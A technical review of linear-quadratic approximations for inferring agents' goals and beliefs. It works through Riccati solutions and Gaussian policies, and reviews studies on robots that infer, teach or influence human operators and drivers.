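# Linear-quadratic approximation in inferring agents' goals and beliefs, and its limits

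## How linear-quadratic problems make inference about agents solvable

Inverse planning means inferring the goals, preferences or beliefs of a person, animal or machine from its actions. Control engineers call this inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Assistive robots need it to work out what their users are trying to do, and self-driving cars need it to predict other drivers. Movement scientists use it to identify the trade-offs behind reaching movements.

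The main difficulty is computational. To judge how well a hypothesis explains an action, an observer must first work out what the agent would have done if the hypothesis were true. This means solving a control problem, and most control problems have no known closed-form solution. Linear-quadratic (LQ) problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action and the cost is quadratic in both, do have one. Researchers therefore often replace the real problem with an LQ problem. Inference then requires little computation and can occasionally be done exactly, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the LQ problem matches the real one.

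### Agents, costs and noisy optimality

A state is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a robot's hand. At each time step the agent chooses an action, such as a force. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state. A cost function assigns a number to every state and action, and the agent tries to keep their sum over time low. Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the cost-to-go of a state is the total future cost if the agent acts optimally from there.

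People and animals do not act optimally all the time, so most work on inverse planning uses a noisily optimal agent. Let C(x, u) be the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. The agent then chooses u with probability density

p(u | x) = exp(−C(x, u)) / ∫ exp(−C(x, v)) dv,

where the integral runs over every action v that the agent could have taken. Cheap mistakes are common under this rule and expensive ones rare. The probability of the observed actions under a hypothesis is the likelihood of that hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any observation, and rescales the products to give the posterior.

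Inverse planning is also a theory of how people understand one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed volunteers animated agents moving through simple mazes and asked what the agents' goals were. Their model assumes that an agent can stay put or step in one of eight directions. It penalizes distance, and a single noise parameter sets how strictly the agent follows the best route. Three experiments quantitatively supported the idea that people's guesses about goals approximate Bayesian inference over such agents. Baker and colleagues also warn that using the principle of rationality to infer mental states from actions is much harder than using it to plan, since many mental states can explain one action and the observer has to search among them.

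### Why each hypothesis is expensive

For a fixed list of goals, the computation needed for exact inference grows as the number of goals times the planning effort per step times the number of steps, according to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a study of goal inference when the possible goals are open-ended. This is manageable for three goals in a maze. But an unknown such as a person's estimate of a robot's inertia can take a continuous range of values, and an algorithm has to plan again for each value it tries. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the plain Bayesian method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times.

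Each of those solutions can be infeasible to compute. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A grid with 50 values per dimension has 2,500 cells for one position and one velocity, but about 15.6 billion for three of each. Continuous actions add to the difficulty because the integral in the denominator above requires the cost of every action the agent did not take.

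An agent's beliefs may also change while the observer watches. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) studies people who are learning to steer an unfamiliar robot arm. A learner's idea of how the arm responds shifts from moment to moment, so each time step has a new policy, which means a new control problem to solve.

LQ approximation is one of several ways to make inference about agents solvable. Bajgar, Abate and their co-authors search over the long-run values of actions and compute the reward from them, which takes one step, whereas computing the values from a reward takes a full planning run. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to neural networks and learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. Their posterior is still an approximation, because nobody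 can calculate the exact one outside a few special cases, such as an LQ problem with an unknown goal.

### The LQ problem and its Gaussian policy

In an LQ problem the dynamics and the cost per step are

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ.

The matrix A describes how the state would evolve if the agent did nothing, and B describes how actions change it. Q sets the penalty for being away from the zero state, and R sets the penalty for effort, which must be positive for any nonzero action. The superscript T marks a transpose. In the simplest version, the agent plans over an infinite horizon.

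The problem is solvable because quadratic functions stay quadratic. Suppose that the cost-to-go from the next step onwards is xᵀPx for some matrix P. The total cost of acting now is then

C(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu),

which, for a fixed state, is a bowl-shaped function of u. The bottom of the bowl lies at u = −Kx, where

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

K is the gain, the matrix that turns a state into the best action. Putting this action back into C gives a new quadratic function of x, with a new matrix in place of P. Repeating the step, one moves backwards through time until the matrix stops changing. At that point it satisfies the discrete-time Riccati equation:

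P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

A solution that keeps the system stable is guaranteed to exist if the actions can stabilise the system and the cost depends on any motion that would otherwise grow without limit. For the object with three positions and three velocities, P has 36 entries, which replace the 15.6 billion grid cells.

The integral over actions goes away too. Completing the square in C gives

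C(x, u) = xᵀPx + (u + Kx)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u + Kx).

The first term does not depend on the action, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator of the noisily optimal policy. This leaves the exponential of a negative quadratic in u, so the policy is a Gaussian distribution with mean −Kx and covariance (2R + 2BᵀPB)⁻¹. Tian and colleagues derive this formula to get a likelihood for their operators' actions. If the cost is defined with a factor of one half in front, the 2s in the covariance disappear. The agent's actions vary less in directions where a mistake adds more to the cost.

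The derivation uses C(x, u), the cost of one possibly mistaken action followed by perfect ones, but a noisy agent will keep making mistakes, and in a general problem it should plan for them. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, study an agent that does. Their agent minimises expected cost, discounted by a factor γ per step, and earns a bonus for randomness whose size depends on a temperature τ. They prove that the best admissible random policy is Gaussian, with mean −Kx and covariance (τ/2)(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹. When τ is one and γ approaches one, this is the formula above. The temperature affects only the spread, not P or K. In an LQ problem, future mistakes add the same amount to the cost of every present action, so the agent can ignore them. This holds even if the disturbances acting on the system are not Gaussian.

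### A one-dimensional example

In one example, the state is a single number and A = B = Q = R = 1. The agent pushes a point along a line, and its penalty at each step is the square of the point's distance from zero plus the square of the push. Working backwards from a last step with P = 1, the recursion gives 1.5, then 1.6, then 1.615, and soon settles at 1.618. At the fixed point P² = P + 1, so P is the golden ratio. The gain is K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618, and the variance of the action is 1/(2 + 2P) = 0.191. From state 1 the agent pushes by −0.618 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.44.

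Suppose the agent wants to reach an unknown point g instead of zero, so that its cost is (x − g)² + u². If we measure the state from g, the problem is the same as before, so the gain and the variance do not change, and the mean action becomes 0.618(g − x). An observer starts with a Gaussian prior for g with mean 0 and variance 1, and sees the agent at state 0 take the action 0.5.

From that action alone, the observer would estimate the goal at 0.5/0.618 = 0.809, with a variance of 0.191/0.618² = 0.5. To combine Gaussian beliefs, the observer adds their precisions, which are the inverses of their variances. The prior has precision 1 and the action contributes precision 2, so the posterior has precision 3 and variance 1/3. Its mean is the weighted average (1 × 0 + 2 × 0.809)/3 = 0.539, which is two thirds of the way from the prior mean to the estimate from the action alone.

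Inferring the goal from more actions is no harder. If the agent is next at 0.5 and pushes by 0.2, the new action implies a goal of 0.824, and the posterior moves to a mean of 0.653 and a variance of 0.2. After n actions the variance is 1/(1 + 2n), whatever the actions were. The observer only has to solve one Riccati equation, at the start.

### Which unknowns keep the posterior Gaussian

The example works because the goal shifts the agent's mean action proportionally and affects nothing else. In general, the posterior is exactly Gaussian if the prior is Gaussian, the mean action is a linear function of the unknown, possibly plus a constant, and the covariance of the action does not depend on the unknown. A goal state meets these conditions. Goals that take continuing effort to hold, such as hovering at a height, add a term to the formula for the best action, but that term is also linear in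 the goal. If there are only a few candidate goals, the posterior is a short table of probabilities, and the same gain applies to every goal.

Cost weights and dynamics are a different matter, because they pass through the Riccati equation. Tian and colleagues allow for both, since a person may be unsure of their own preferences (Q and R) or of how a robot moves (A and B). In the one-dimensional example, let the weight on distance be an unknown q and keep the other constants at 1. Then P = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2, and q affects both the mean and the spread of the action. Suppose that the observer sees the agent at state 1 take the action −0.5:

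| Weight q | P | Gain K | Action variance | Likelihood of −0.5 at state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.390 | 0.305 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4.828 | 0.828 | 0.086 | 0.73 |

Every likelihood in the table comes from a formula, without simulation or numerical integration. But the likelihood is not Gaussian in q, and no Gaussian posterior could be exactly right because q cannot be negative. The table also shows that a single action can reveal little about a weight, since the likelihoods differ by only about a quarter over a sixteenfold range of q. If the agent had been at state 0, its mean action would have been zero for every q, and only the scatter of repeated actions would have given information about q.

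With one or two unknown weights, an observer can evaluate the likelihood on a grid. With more, the observer usually either draws samples from the posterior, solving the Riccati equation once per sample, or maximizes the likelihood by gradient ascent. The gradient requires the derivative of P with respect to the unknown weights. Because P is defined only as the solution of an equation, one finds this derivative by differentiating the equation. In the example, the equation is P² = q(1 + P), so dP/dq = (1 + P)/(2P − q), or 1.17 at q = 1. The matrix equation can be differentiated the same way, and Tian and colleagues use the resulting formulas to train a neural network through the Riccati equation.

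When a goal and some weights are both unknown, the observer can combine the two methods. For any fixed weights, the posterior over the goal is Gaussian, so the observer can use a formula to integrate out the goal and then search over the weights alone.

### Approximating once, or again along a trajectory

Few real systems are linear. The simplest remedy is to approximate the dynamics by their tangent at one operating point and the cost by a quadratic, and to use that approximation throughout. This works for a system that stays close to the chosen point, but not for the pendulum in Todorov and Li's *A generalized iterative LQG method for locally-optimal feedback control*, which a motor must swing upright within four seconds. Gravity gives the pendulum an angular acceleration of −4 sin θ, where θ is the angle from hanging straight down. Near the bottom, −4θ is a good approximation, but at the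 top it gives −12.6 when the true value is zero. The motor is also too weak to lift the pendulum directly, since its torque limit of 2 is only enough to hold the pendulum still at 30 degrees. The pendulum must therefore rock its way up through the whole range of angles, and no single tangent describes that motion.

The iterative LQ method replaces the single approximation by a sequence of them:

1. Guess a sequence of actions, and simulate the true dynamics to obtain a trajectory.
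2. At every time step of that trajectory, expand the dynamics to first order and the cost to second order. The variables are now deviations from the trajectory, δx and δu, and each time step has its own A, B, Q and R.
3. Work backwards from the last step with a Riccati recursion. This gives a correction δu = l + L δx for each step, where l is a change to the planned action and L is a gain.
4. Apply the corrections forwards to get a new action sequence and a new trajectory. Keep them if the total cost has fallen. Otherwise repeat the calculation with a more cautious step.
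5. Stop when the new action sequence hardly differs from the old one.

The term l makes the method iterative, because without it every deviation would remain zero and the first guess would never improve. When the problem is not truly LQ, the quadratic function of δu in the backward pass can curve downwards in some direction and have no minimum. Todorov and Li therefore set negative curvatures to zero and add a positive constant to all the curvatures. They raise the constant after a failed step and lower it after a successful one. They designed the method with models of the human arm in mind, including one with ten state dimensions and six muscle groups.

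The result is only locally optimal. No small change to the trajectory lowers the cost, but a very different trajectory might, such as one that rocks the pendulum the other way first. A different goal sends the agent along a different trajectory, so an observer has to run the method separately for each hypothesis. The matrices now depend on the trajectory, which depends on the goal, so even the posterior over an unknown goal is no longer exactly Gaussian. The policy around each trajectory is still Gaussian, which keeps the likelihood in closed form, but a Gaussian has only one peak. If a driver has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, a single run finds only one of them.

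Levine and Koltun avoid the repeated runs by using the Laplace approximation to fit a Gaussian to whole action sequences around the observed one. When several agents each minimise their own quadratic cost, the problem becomes a linear-quadratic game, and the backward pass has to solve for all their gains together.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, unlike the problems so far, the agent doesn't know its exact state. Gaussian noise disturbs the motion, and the agent receives only noisy linear measurements of the state, so it has to act on a belief about it. The correct belief is Gaussian, and the Kalman filter computes it by predicting the next state from the dynamics, then moving that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement.

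The best action in an LQG problem is −K times the mean of the agent's belief about the state, with the same K that the agent would use if it could see the state. This is the separation principle. The gain depends on the dynamics and the costs but not the noise, and the filter depends on the dynamics and the noise but not the costs, so one can solve for each independently. In the one-dimensional example, let the disturbance and the measurement error each have variance 1. The variance of the agent's prediction then satisfies the same equation as P and equals 1.618, and at each step the agent corrects its estimate by 0.618 of the gap between measurement and prediction. The equations match because the filter has its own Riccati equation, which mirrors the one for control.

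Separation also limits which agents an LQG model can represent. An LQG agent's uncertainty changes in the same way whatever it does, so it never has a reason to act in order to see better. The model therefore can't represent someone who walks over to a lamp to read a map. Noise in living bodies doesn't fit the LQG model either. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) note in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* that the errors of human senses and muscles grow with the size of the signal. Todorov and Li show that noise that grows with the action does change the best policy, much as an extra penalty on effort would.

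For nonlinear systems, the usual substitute is the extended Kalman filter, which linearises the system at the current estimate and then updates the belief as before. Li and Todorov's *An Iterative Optimal Control and Estimation Design for Nonlinear Stochastic System* pairs a filter with the iterative method above and improves the filter and the control law in turn until both converge. The observer's problem is harder than the agent's because the observer sees the state but not the agent's belief. An action that seems to reflect a strange preference may therefore be a sensible response to a mistaken estimate.

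### Kalman's inverse problem and what behaviour leaves open

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of finding all the cost functions that would make a given control law optimal, which allowed for the possibility of more than one. He analysed the case of linear dynamics, a fixed linear control law, a fully visible state, quadratic costs and a single control variable.

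Multiplying the cost matrices Q and R by ten leaves the gain K unchanged. It would cut the variance of a noisily optimal agent's actions to a tenth, but a tenfold higher temperature would undo that. Unless the observer knows the temperature, only the ratio of cost to temperature is identifiable, so researchers normally fix either the cost scale or the temperature by convention.

Behaviour can leave more than the scale of the cost undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses a one-dimensional problem inspired by Kalman's and finds a whole family of quadratic rewards that fit the same Gaussian policy. For example, the pushing agent's cost was x² + u², but a second agent with the cost 2.618(u + 0.618x)² has exactly the same policy, including its mean and variance. The second agent's cost penalises only departures from the rule u = −0.618x, regardless of its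 position. No amount of data from this system can distinguish the two agents, but they respond differently if the system changes. If each push becomes half as effective, the first agent recalculates and raises its gain to 0.781, while the second keeps its gain at 0.618. An observer who had chosen the wrong cost would have predicted well until that change. Ruling out costs that multiply state by action removes this particular ambiguity, but the observer has to assume this restriction, because it cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

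Recent engineering work often accepts any cost function that reproduces the agent's behavior, even if it isn't the agent's true one. In *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026), the learner chooses R freely and looks for any Q that reproduces the expert's gain. Such a Q is enough to imitate the expert on the same system, but it is weaker evidence about what the expert wants.

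Kalman's control laws were exact, but a clumsy human demonstration may not be optimal for any cost function in the family. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, dealt with this by choosing the most random policy that reproduces certain averages of the demonstrated behaviour, with randomness measured given what the agent could have known at each moment. The resulting agent is noisily optimal and plans for its own randomness. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, they derived this policy in closed form, and the averages to match are those of products of the state variables, such as squared height or height times speed.

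They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with linearised dynamics. For demonstrations, they used five flights of 100 time steps each, made by adding noise to the actions of a good hovering controller. An earlier method, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such cost existed. Measured by the original cost, the controller built on the maximum-entropy cost did better than the demonstrations. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as they did when the true cost is quadratic, as it was here. The test therefore showed that the method can learn from poor demonstrations, but it did not show how well the method works when the approximation is poor. Two years later, Levine and Koltun remarked that researchers had applied such LQ inverse methods only to tasks that already met the LQ assumptions. They attributed this to the difficulty of applying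 a quadratic cost learned around one path to other states.

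## A robot arm that teaches its operator

An inference method that assumes a person's goal or belief is fixed cannot track someone who is still learning. Tian and colleagues wanted their robot arm to infer how an operator's understanding of it changes, and then to move in ways that speed up that change.

A new operator might underestimate the arm's inertia. When the arm lags behind the first gesture, the operator revises the estimate. Tian and colleagues call the current estimate the person's internal model and write it as a vector θ. θ can represent the dynamics as the person imagines them (A and B), the person's preferences (Q and R), or a goal.

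### Treating learning as a dynamical system

The internal model gets dynamics of its own:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ).

The function f describes how the person learns from the states x and actions u so far. Cognitive scientists have proposed several forms for it, including Bayesian updating and gradient steps, and people also show biases that fit neither. Tian and colleagues therefore fit f to the recorded states and actions of people learning a task. Nobody can record an internal model directly, so they choose the f and the starting model θ₀ that maximise the sum of log p(uₜ | xₜ; θₜ) over all recorded steps, where p is the policy of a noisily optimal agent.

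That policy simplifies the person's planning in two ways. At each moment, the person plans as if the current θ were correct, without allowing for later learning. The person also plans as if the robot added nothing to the motion, a reasonable assumption for someone who works alone or does not notice the guidance.

Even so, the exact calculation is infeasible. Scoring one candidate f on one recording requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem for each time step, and a gradient-based search over f also requires computing how each step's policy would change if θ changed slightly.

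### One Riccati equation per time step

With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, finding each of those solutions reduces to solving a Riccati equation, and the policy is the Gaussian derived in the previous section.

The one-dimensional example shows how an action can reveal a belief about dynamics. Let b be the operator's estimate of how far one unit of push moves the point. The gain is K = (√(b² + 4) − b)/2. Suppose the operator thinks pushes are half as effective as they really are (b = 0.5). From state 1, the operator will push by −0.781 on average and expect the point to land at 0.61, but it will land at 0.22. As the operator learns the true value of 1, the gain falls to 0.618. An observer who knows the costs can recover the belief at any moment from the gain, using b = 1/K − K.

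The gain is ambiguous if the costs are unknown. An operator who has b right but weighs distance 2.78 times as heavily as effort also has a gain of 0.781, and the two operators would differ only in the scatter of their actions. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person knows the objective in their experiments on dynamics and knows the dynamics in their experiments on objectives.

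They represent f by a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A small network encodes each triple of state, action and next state, and the transformer predicts the next θ from the sequence of encodings. To train it, they multiply the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ by the derivative of θ with respect to the network's weights. They get the first by differentiating the Riccati equation, and standard software computes the second.

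The LQ assumption thus restricts what a person can believe and how the person plans, but leaves the form of learning almost entirely open.

### Planning with the learned model

The robot then plans over a state that combines the physical state x with the person's internal model θ. It executes the average of its own command and the person's, u = (u_R + u_H)/2. When its job is to teach, its cost at each step is

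‖θ − θ*‖² + ‖u − u_H‖²,

where θ* holds the true values. The first term penalises errors in the person's internal model, and the other penalises overriding the person. Nothing in this cost prescribes a way of teaching. A useful strategy has to come out of the planning.

The robot's problem is not LQ, because f is a neural network. Tian and colleagues solve it with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. They run the trials on their model of the person, in one long computation before the robot interacts with anyone.

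### Simulated learners

In simulation, they could compare the inferred θ with the true one. They collected 50 demonstrations in each of four environments, with random starting states and random robot actions.

| Environment | What the simulated person learns about | Numbers the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lunar lander upright | How strongly the engine changes the tilt | 2 |
| Steering an arm with a faulty motor | The arm's responsiveness and its lag | 4 |
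| Putting an object in one of three trays | Which tray to aim for | 2 |
| Picking up a cup | Whether to go straight there or come down from above | 3 |

In the first two environments, they simulated gradient learners and threshold learners. A gradient learner shifts θ after each step in the direction that makes the executed command more probable under the noisily optimal policy. A threshold learner does the same but ignores small gradients. For the trays and the cup, they used gradient learners and Bayesian learners, who hold a probability for each hypothesis and multiply it by the likelihood of the executed command under that hypothesis.

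During training on the lander and the arm, the likelihood of the actions rose and the error in the predicted θ fell. The teaching robot corrected people's internal models about as fast as one that planned with the true f, and much faster than practice alone or random nudges. It stopped intervening once the person's model was good enough, except with threshold learners on the arm. Those learners stop learning when the gradient is small, so the robot kept intervening.

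With the trays and the cup, the robot's cost covered only the task and the amount of intervention, with no term for teaching. Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot knew which tray had room and which grasp would work. The robot still intervened strongly at first, which changed the person's aim and reduced the help needed later. A robot that treated the person's aim as fixed intervened too little at the start, had a higher task cost and ended up just executing the person's commands.

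### Tests with real operators

Participants in the user study steered a seven-joint arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to move its hand through four goals on a table, tracing a diamond. Software biased the arm in one of two directions, creating two "new" robots. Tian and colleagues fitted f to data from twelve people who practised without help. In the test, ten other people each used one robot with teaching and the other without, in varying order, for three runs of about a minute each. Between the two conditions, they drove the arm without the bias to reset their expectations.

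The measure was the squared distance between a participant's command and the best command under the arm's true dynamics. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best ones with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The paths show that the robot taught by exaggerating the bias at the start, which made it easier to notice. The participants' later motion was straighter.

Participants' ratings of their own performance (p = 0.689) and of their understanding of the robot (p = 0.299) showed no significant effect. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice the difference.

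It is also not certain that the participants learned faster. If they did, the advantage of teaching should have grown between the first and second half of the session, but the evidence for that was only marginal (p = 0.098). The participants also gave their commands while the robot was still blending in its own. A later test without guidance would have been more convincing.

### How much of this tests the LQ approximation

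The simulated people had quadratic costs and followed the same policy that the inference assumed. Even their learning rules used that policy's action likelihood. The simulations therefore show that a transformer can recover a learning rule when the rest of the model is correct, but they don't measure how wrong the inferred beliefs would be for a person with a different kind of cost or a system with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

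The lander's dynamics were exactly linear, since the simulation tracked only its tilt and angular velocity. The simulated arm was nearly linear because its operator commanded the velocity of the hand, not the torques at seven joints. Its one nonlinearity, the lag, was very mild. With the published numbers, the lag pushes the hand 0.06 units per step away from the goal, whichever side the hand is on, so the push changes sign when the hand crosses the goal. Tian and colleagues hold the sign at its current value each time they solve the LQ problem, so the predicted motion is exact until the hand crosses the goal.

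The simulated learning was also artificial because the gradient rule uses the current state and the executed command, but not the state that follows. In the example that motivates the work, the operator learns by watching the arm lag behind, which requires seeing that next state.

The user study is better evidence, because real operators' costs may not be quadratic. The approximation was good enough to produce a robot whose users gave better commands. But the study did not compare the LQ model with a more exact one, and the participants' true beliefs remain unknown. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias that the policy leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will compensate with wrong values of θ, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways. Errors from the LQ approximation could also be hidden by wrong values of θ. Tian and colleagues say that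 autonomous cars need an extension beyond LQ.

### Inferring fixed beliefs without LQ

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) inferred people's beliefs about the dynamics of brain-machine interfaces, using linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred such beliefs without restricting the form of the dynamics or the rewards. Their method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, as they might for a user who has had some practice but still finds the controls unintuitive.

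The algorithm improves the plan and the hypothesis together, so it doesn't have to solve a full planning problem for each hypothesis. It uses a separate function for each task to approximate the total cost of each action, and a single model of the believed dynamics for all the tasks. For the functions and the model to be consistent, the total cost of an action must equal its immediate cost plus the cost-to-go of the state the person expects next. The algorithm adjusts both to make the observed actions probable and penalizes any inconsistency between them.

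Inference from only one task can give an absurd result, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with known rewards, or a prior that keeps the believed dynamics close to the real ones. They also used a small set of discrete actions, which turns the integral over actions into a sum, and at most seven unknown dynamics parameters in continuous tasks.

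Twelve people played a Lunar Lander game with nine possible landing sites. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their inferred beliefs matched a slower game than the real one. Reddy and colleagues then replaced each command with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player expected. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

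This assistance adapts the machine to a mistaken belief, whereas Tian and colleagues' robot tries to correct the belief. Tracking a changing belief would be harder with this method, because the cost functions it learns are valid for only one belief.

### Influencing people without LQ models

Andrea Bajcsy, one of the authors of the arm study, went on to co-write two papers on influence that do without the LQ step. In the earlier one, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, consider a person and a robot arm who reach for objects on the same table. The robot must get to an object without a collision, even if the person makes the worst possible moves. The value of a state x satisfies

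V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u_R of max over u_H of V(x′) } },

where x′ is the next state, g is positive in a collision, and l is zero or negative when the robot has reached an object. If V(x) is zero or negative, the robot can finish safely from x.

Planning against every possible human move makes a robot too cautious. Pandya and colleagues therefore have the robot plan only against moves that a neural network predicts are likely, given what the robot plans to do. The network predicts a mixture of Gaussians, so it can represent someone who may go for either the mug or the bottle, which a single LQ solution cannot. They include the prediction in the state, which then has 39 dimensions, and use reinforcement learning to find an approximate solution.

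In 1,000 simulated trials, the robot took 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds when the network's predictions did not account for the robot's plan. Collisions were slightly more frequent, at 1.9% compared with 1.5%, and rose to 3.8% when the simulated person always went for the object that seemed to be the robot's goal. Training took 61 hours, and no real people took part.

Influence can also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 10 people drive in a simulator and 45 people make choices online, each in 36 encounters with an autonomous car. The car chose actions to slow the other driver down, using a fixed model of how people respond to its moves. People gave way at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often, and those in the simulator got further along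 the road.

Sagheb and colleagues respond by treating the rules by which a driver's strategy changes as a second hidden quantity, alongside the current strategy, such as aggressive or defensive. These rules can also change, whereas Tian and colleagues' f stays the same after fitting. Sagheb and colleagues' planner keeps a probability distribution over the strategy and the rules, updates it from the driver's actions, and samples possible futures to choose its next move. The costs need not be quadratic.

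They first tried this on simulated drivers who became assertive after the car had cut in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and cautious again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed these drivers more and had fewer collisions than the earlier planner. But its hypotheses matched the two roles the simulated drivers switched between, so this test has the same weakness as the simulations of the arm.

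In the main experiment, twenty people each drove 180 trials in a simulator, 30 with each of three planners on a highway and 30 with each at an intersection. The new planner reduced their progress on both roads compared with the old planner, with or without added random noise. At the intersection it also reduced collisions compared with both alternatives, but on the highway there were about as many collisions as with the noisy planner. Participants found the car harder to predict with the new planner and felt they had to change their own behaviour more.

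Such influence may last in large part because the robot is unpredictable. In a separate study with 11 people, a drone that acted to keep people unsure of its aims had to back away from them less often than a drone with a fixed rule for giving way. The car earned its reward by slowing people down and would have gained nothing from their understanding it better, so this kind of influence is very different from teaching.

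The driving experiments show that a planner can work without LQ models of people even when the other driver keeps adapting. They are a limited test for real traffic, because the cars moved as point masses and there was only one human driver at a time. Sagheb and colleagues say that the computation becomes intractable as the space of possible beliefs grows, as it does with more people.

### Teaching without a model of the learner

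Other researchers also aim to teach, but without inferring beliefs. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, taught simulated car racing by measuring how much a student's driving improved when software shared control. They treated the skills that improved most with help as the ones the student was ready to practise. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built this idea into the assistance. They cite Tian and colleagues and count linear-quadratic dynamics among the strong assumptions in earlier models of students. In the arm study, though, that assumption applies to how the operator plans, and the learning can be nonlinear.

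The method scores each state by the expected reward with assistance minus the expected reward without it. The score is low where the student already copes alone and where help makes no difference. The software steers the student towards high-scoring states and reduces its help there, so that the student can see the effects of their own actions.

Sixty people tried it in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parking. Unlike the operators of the arm, they then drove without assistance, so the results measure what they had learned. In racing, it improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did, and people had about half as many collisions during practice as when they practised alone. Solo practice improved lap times even more, but it did less for smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving. In parking, the advantage over ordinary shared control was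 clearest from starting angles the students had not practised, where it was more than sevenfold.

The method needs an expert controller. In these studies, the scores came from other novices and stayed fixed throughout the session. *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) instead models the learner explicitly. Its nonlinear equations describe how the learner's estimates change from one trial to the next, and an algorithm uses them to choose practice targets.

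Srivastava, Ouyang and their co-authors show that one can teach drivers without an LQ model or any other model of their beliefs. The scores indicate where a student would benefit from practice, but not why. A driver who brakes too late may have misjudged the car or may like driving fast, and a method that estimates neither beliefs nor preferences cannot distinguish these explanations.

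## Driving styles learned from demonstrations

Two people driving the same car on the same road may behave differently because one wants speed and the other wants clearance. If both know how the car responds, the only unknown is each driver's cost function. Levine and Koltun's method for inferring it, which later papers call continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), became widely used to learn drivers' preferences.

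Levine and Koltun learn a reward of a more general form, such as a weighted sum of features like speed and distance from the lane centre, rather than the entries of a quadratic cost matrix. They use the quadratic approximation only to calculate the likelihood.

### The likelihood of a whole drive

The dynamics are deterministic in this method, so the starting state and the actions fix the whole path. Let u be the vector of all the actions in one demonstration, n numbers in total, and let r(u) be the total reward along the path. A noisily optimal driver chooses u with probability density

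p(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(v)) dv.

Calculating r(u) takes one pass along the recorded path. The hard part is again the integral over every alternative v. Levine and Koltun replace the reward inside it by a second-order expansion around the demonstrated actions:

r(v) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(v − u) + ½(v − u)ᵀH(v − u).

The gradient g holds the first derivatives of the total reward with respect to the actions, and the Hessian H holds the second derivatives. The factor exp(r(u)) now appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. What remains in the denominator is a Gaussian integral, which has the value (2π)^(n/2) |−H|^(−1/2) exp(−½gᵀH⁻¹g) if the reward curves downwards in every direction. Taking logarithms gives

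log p(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π.

The paper's log-likelihood formula contains log|H|, a misprint for log|−H|. The line before it has |−H|, and the two determinants have opposite signs when n is odd.

The first term is zero if the demonstration is at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second term is larger for steeper peaks. A hypothesis therefore scores well if it places the driver's actions near the top of a sharp peak. Suppose there is a single action with reward −w(u − a)², the target a is known, and the driver misses it by 0.5. Then g has size w and H = −2w, so the first two terms add up to −w/4 + ½ log(2w), which is −0.13 for w = 0.5, 0.19 for w = 2 and −0.61 for w = 8. The maximum is at w = 2, because larger misses would be expected with a smaller weight, and this miss would be too improbable with a larger one. This result is exact because the reward is quadratic,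 but for other rewards it is a Laplace approximation.

### Why linear dynamics make long drives affordable

With n unknowns, solving for H⁻¹g takes time proportional to n³, so a drive twice as long takes eight times as long to evaluate. Levine and Koltun reduce this by splitting the Hessian into three parts:

H = Hᵤ + J Hₓ Jᵀ + D.

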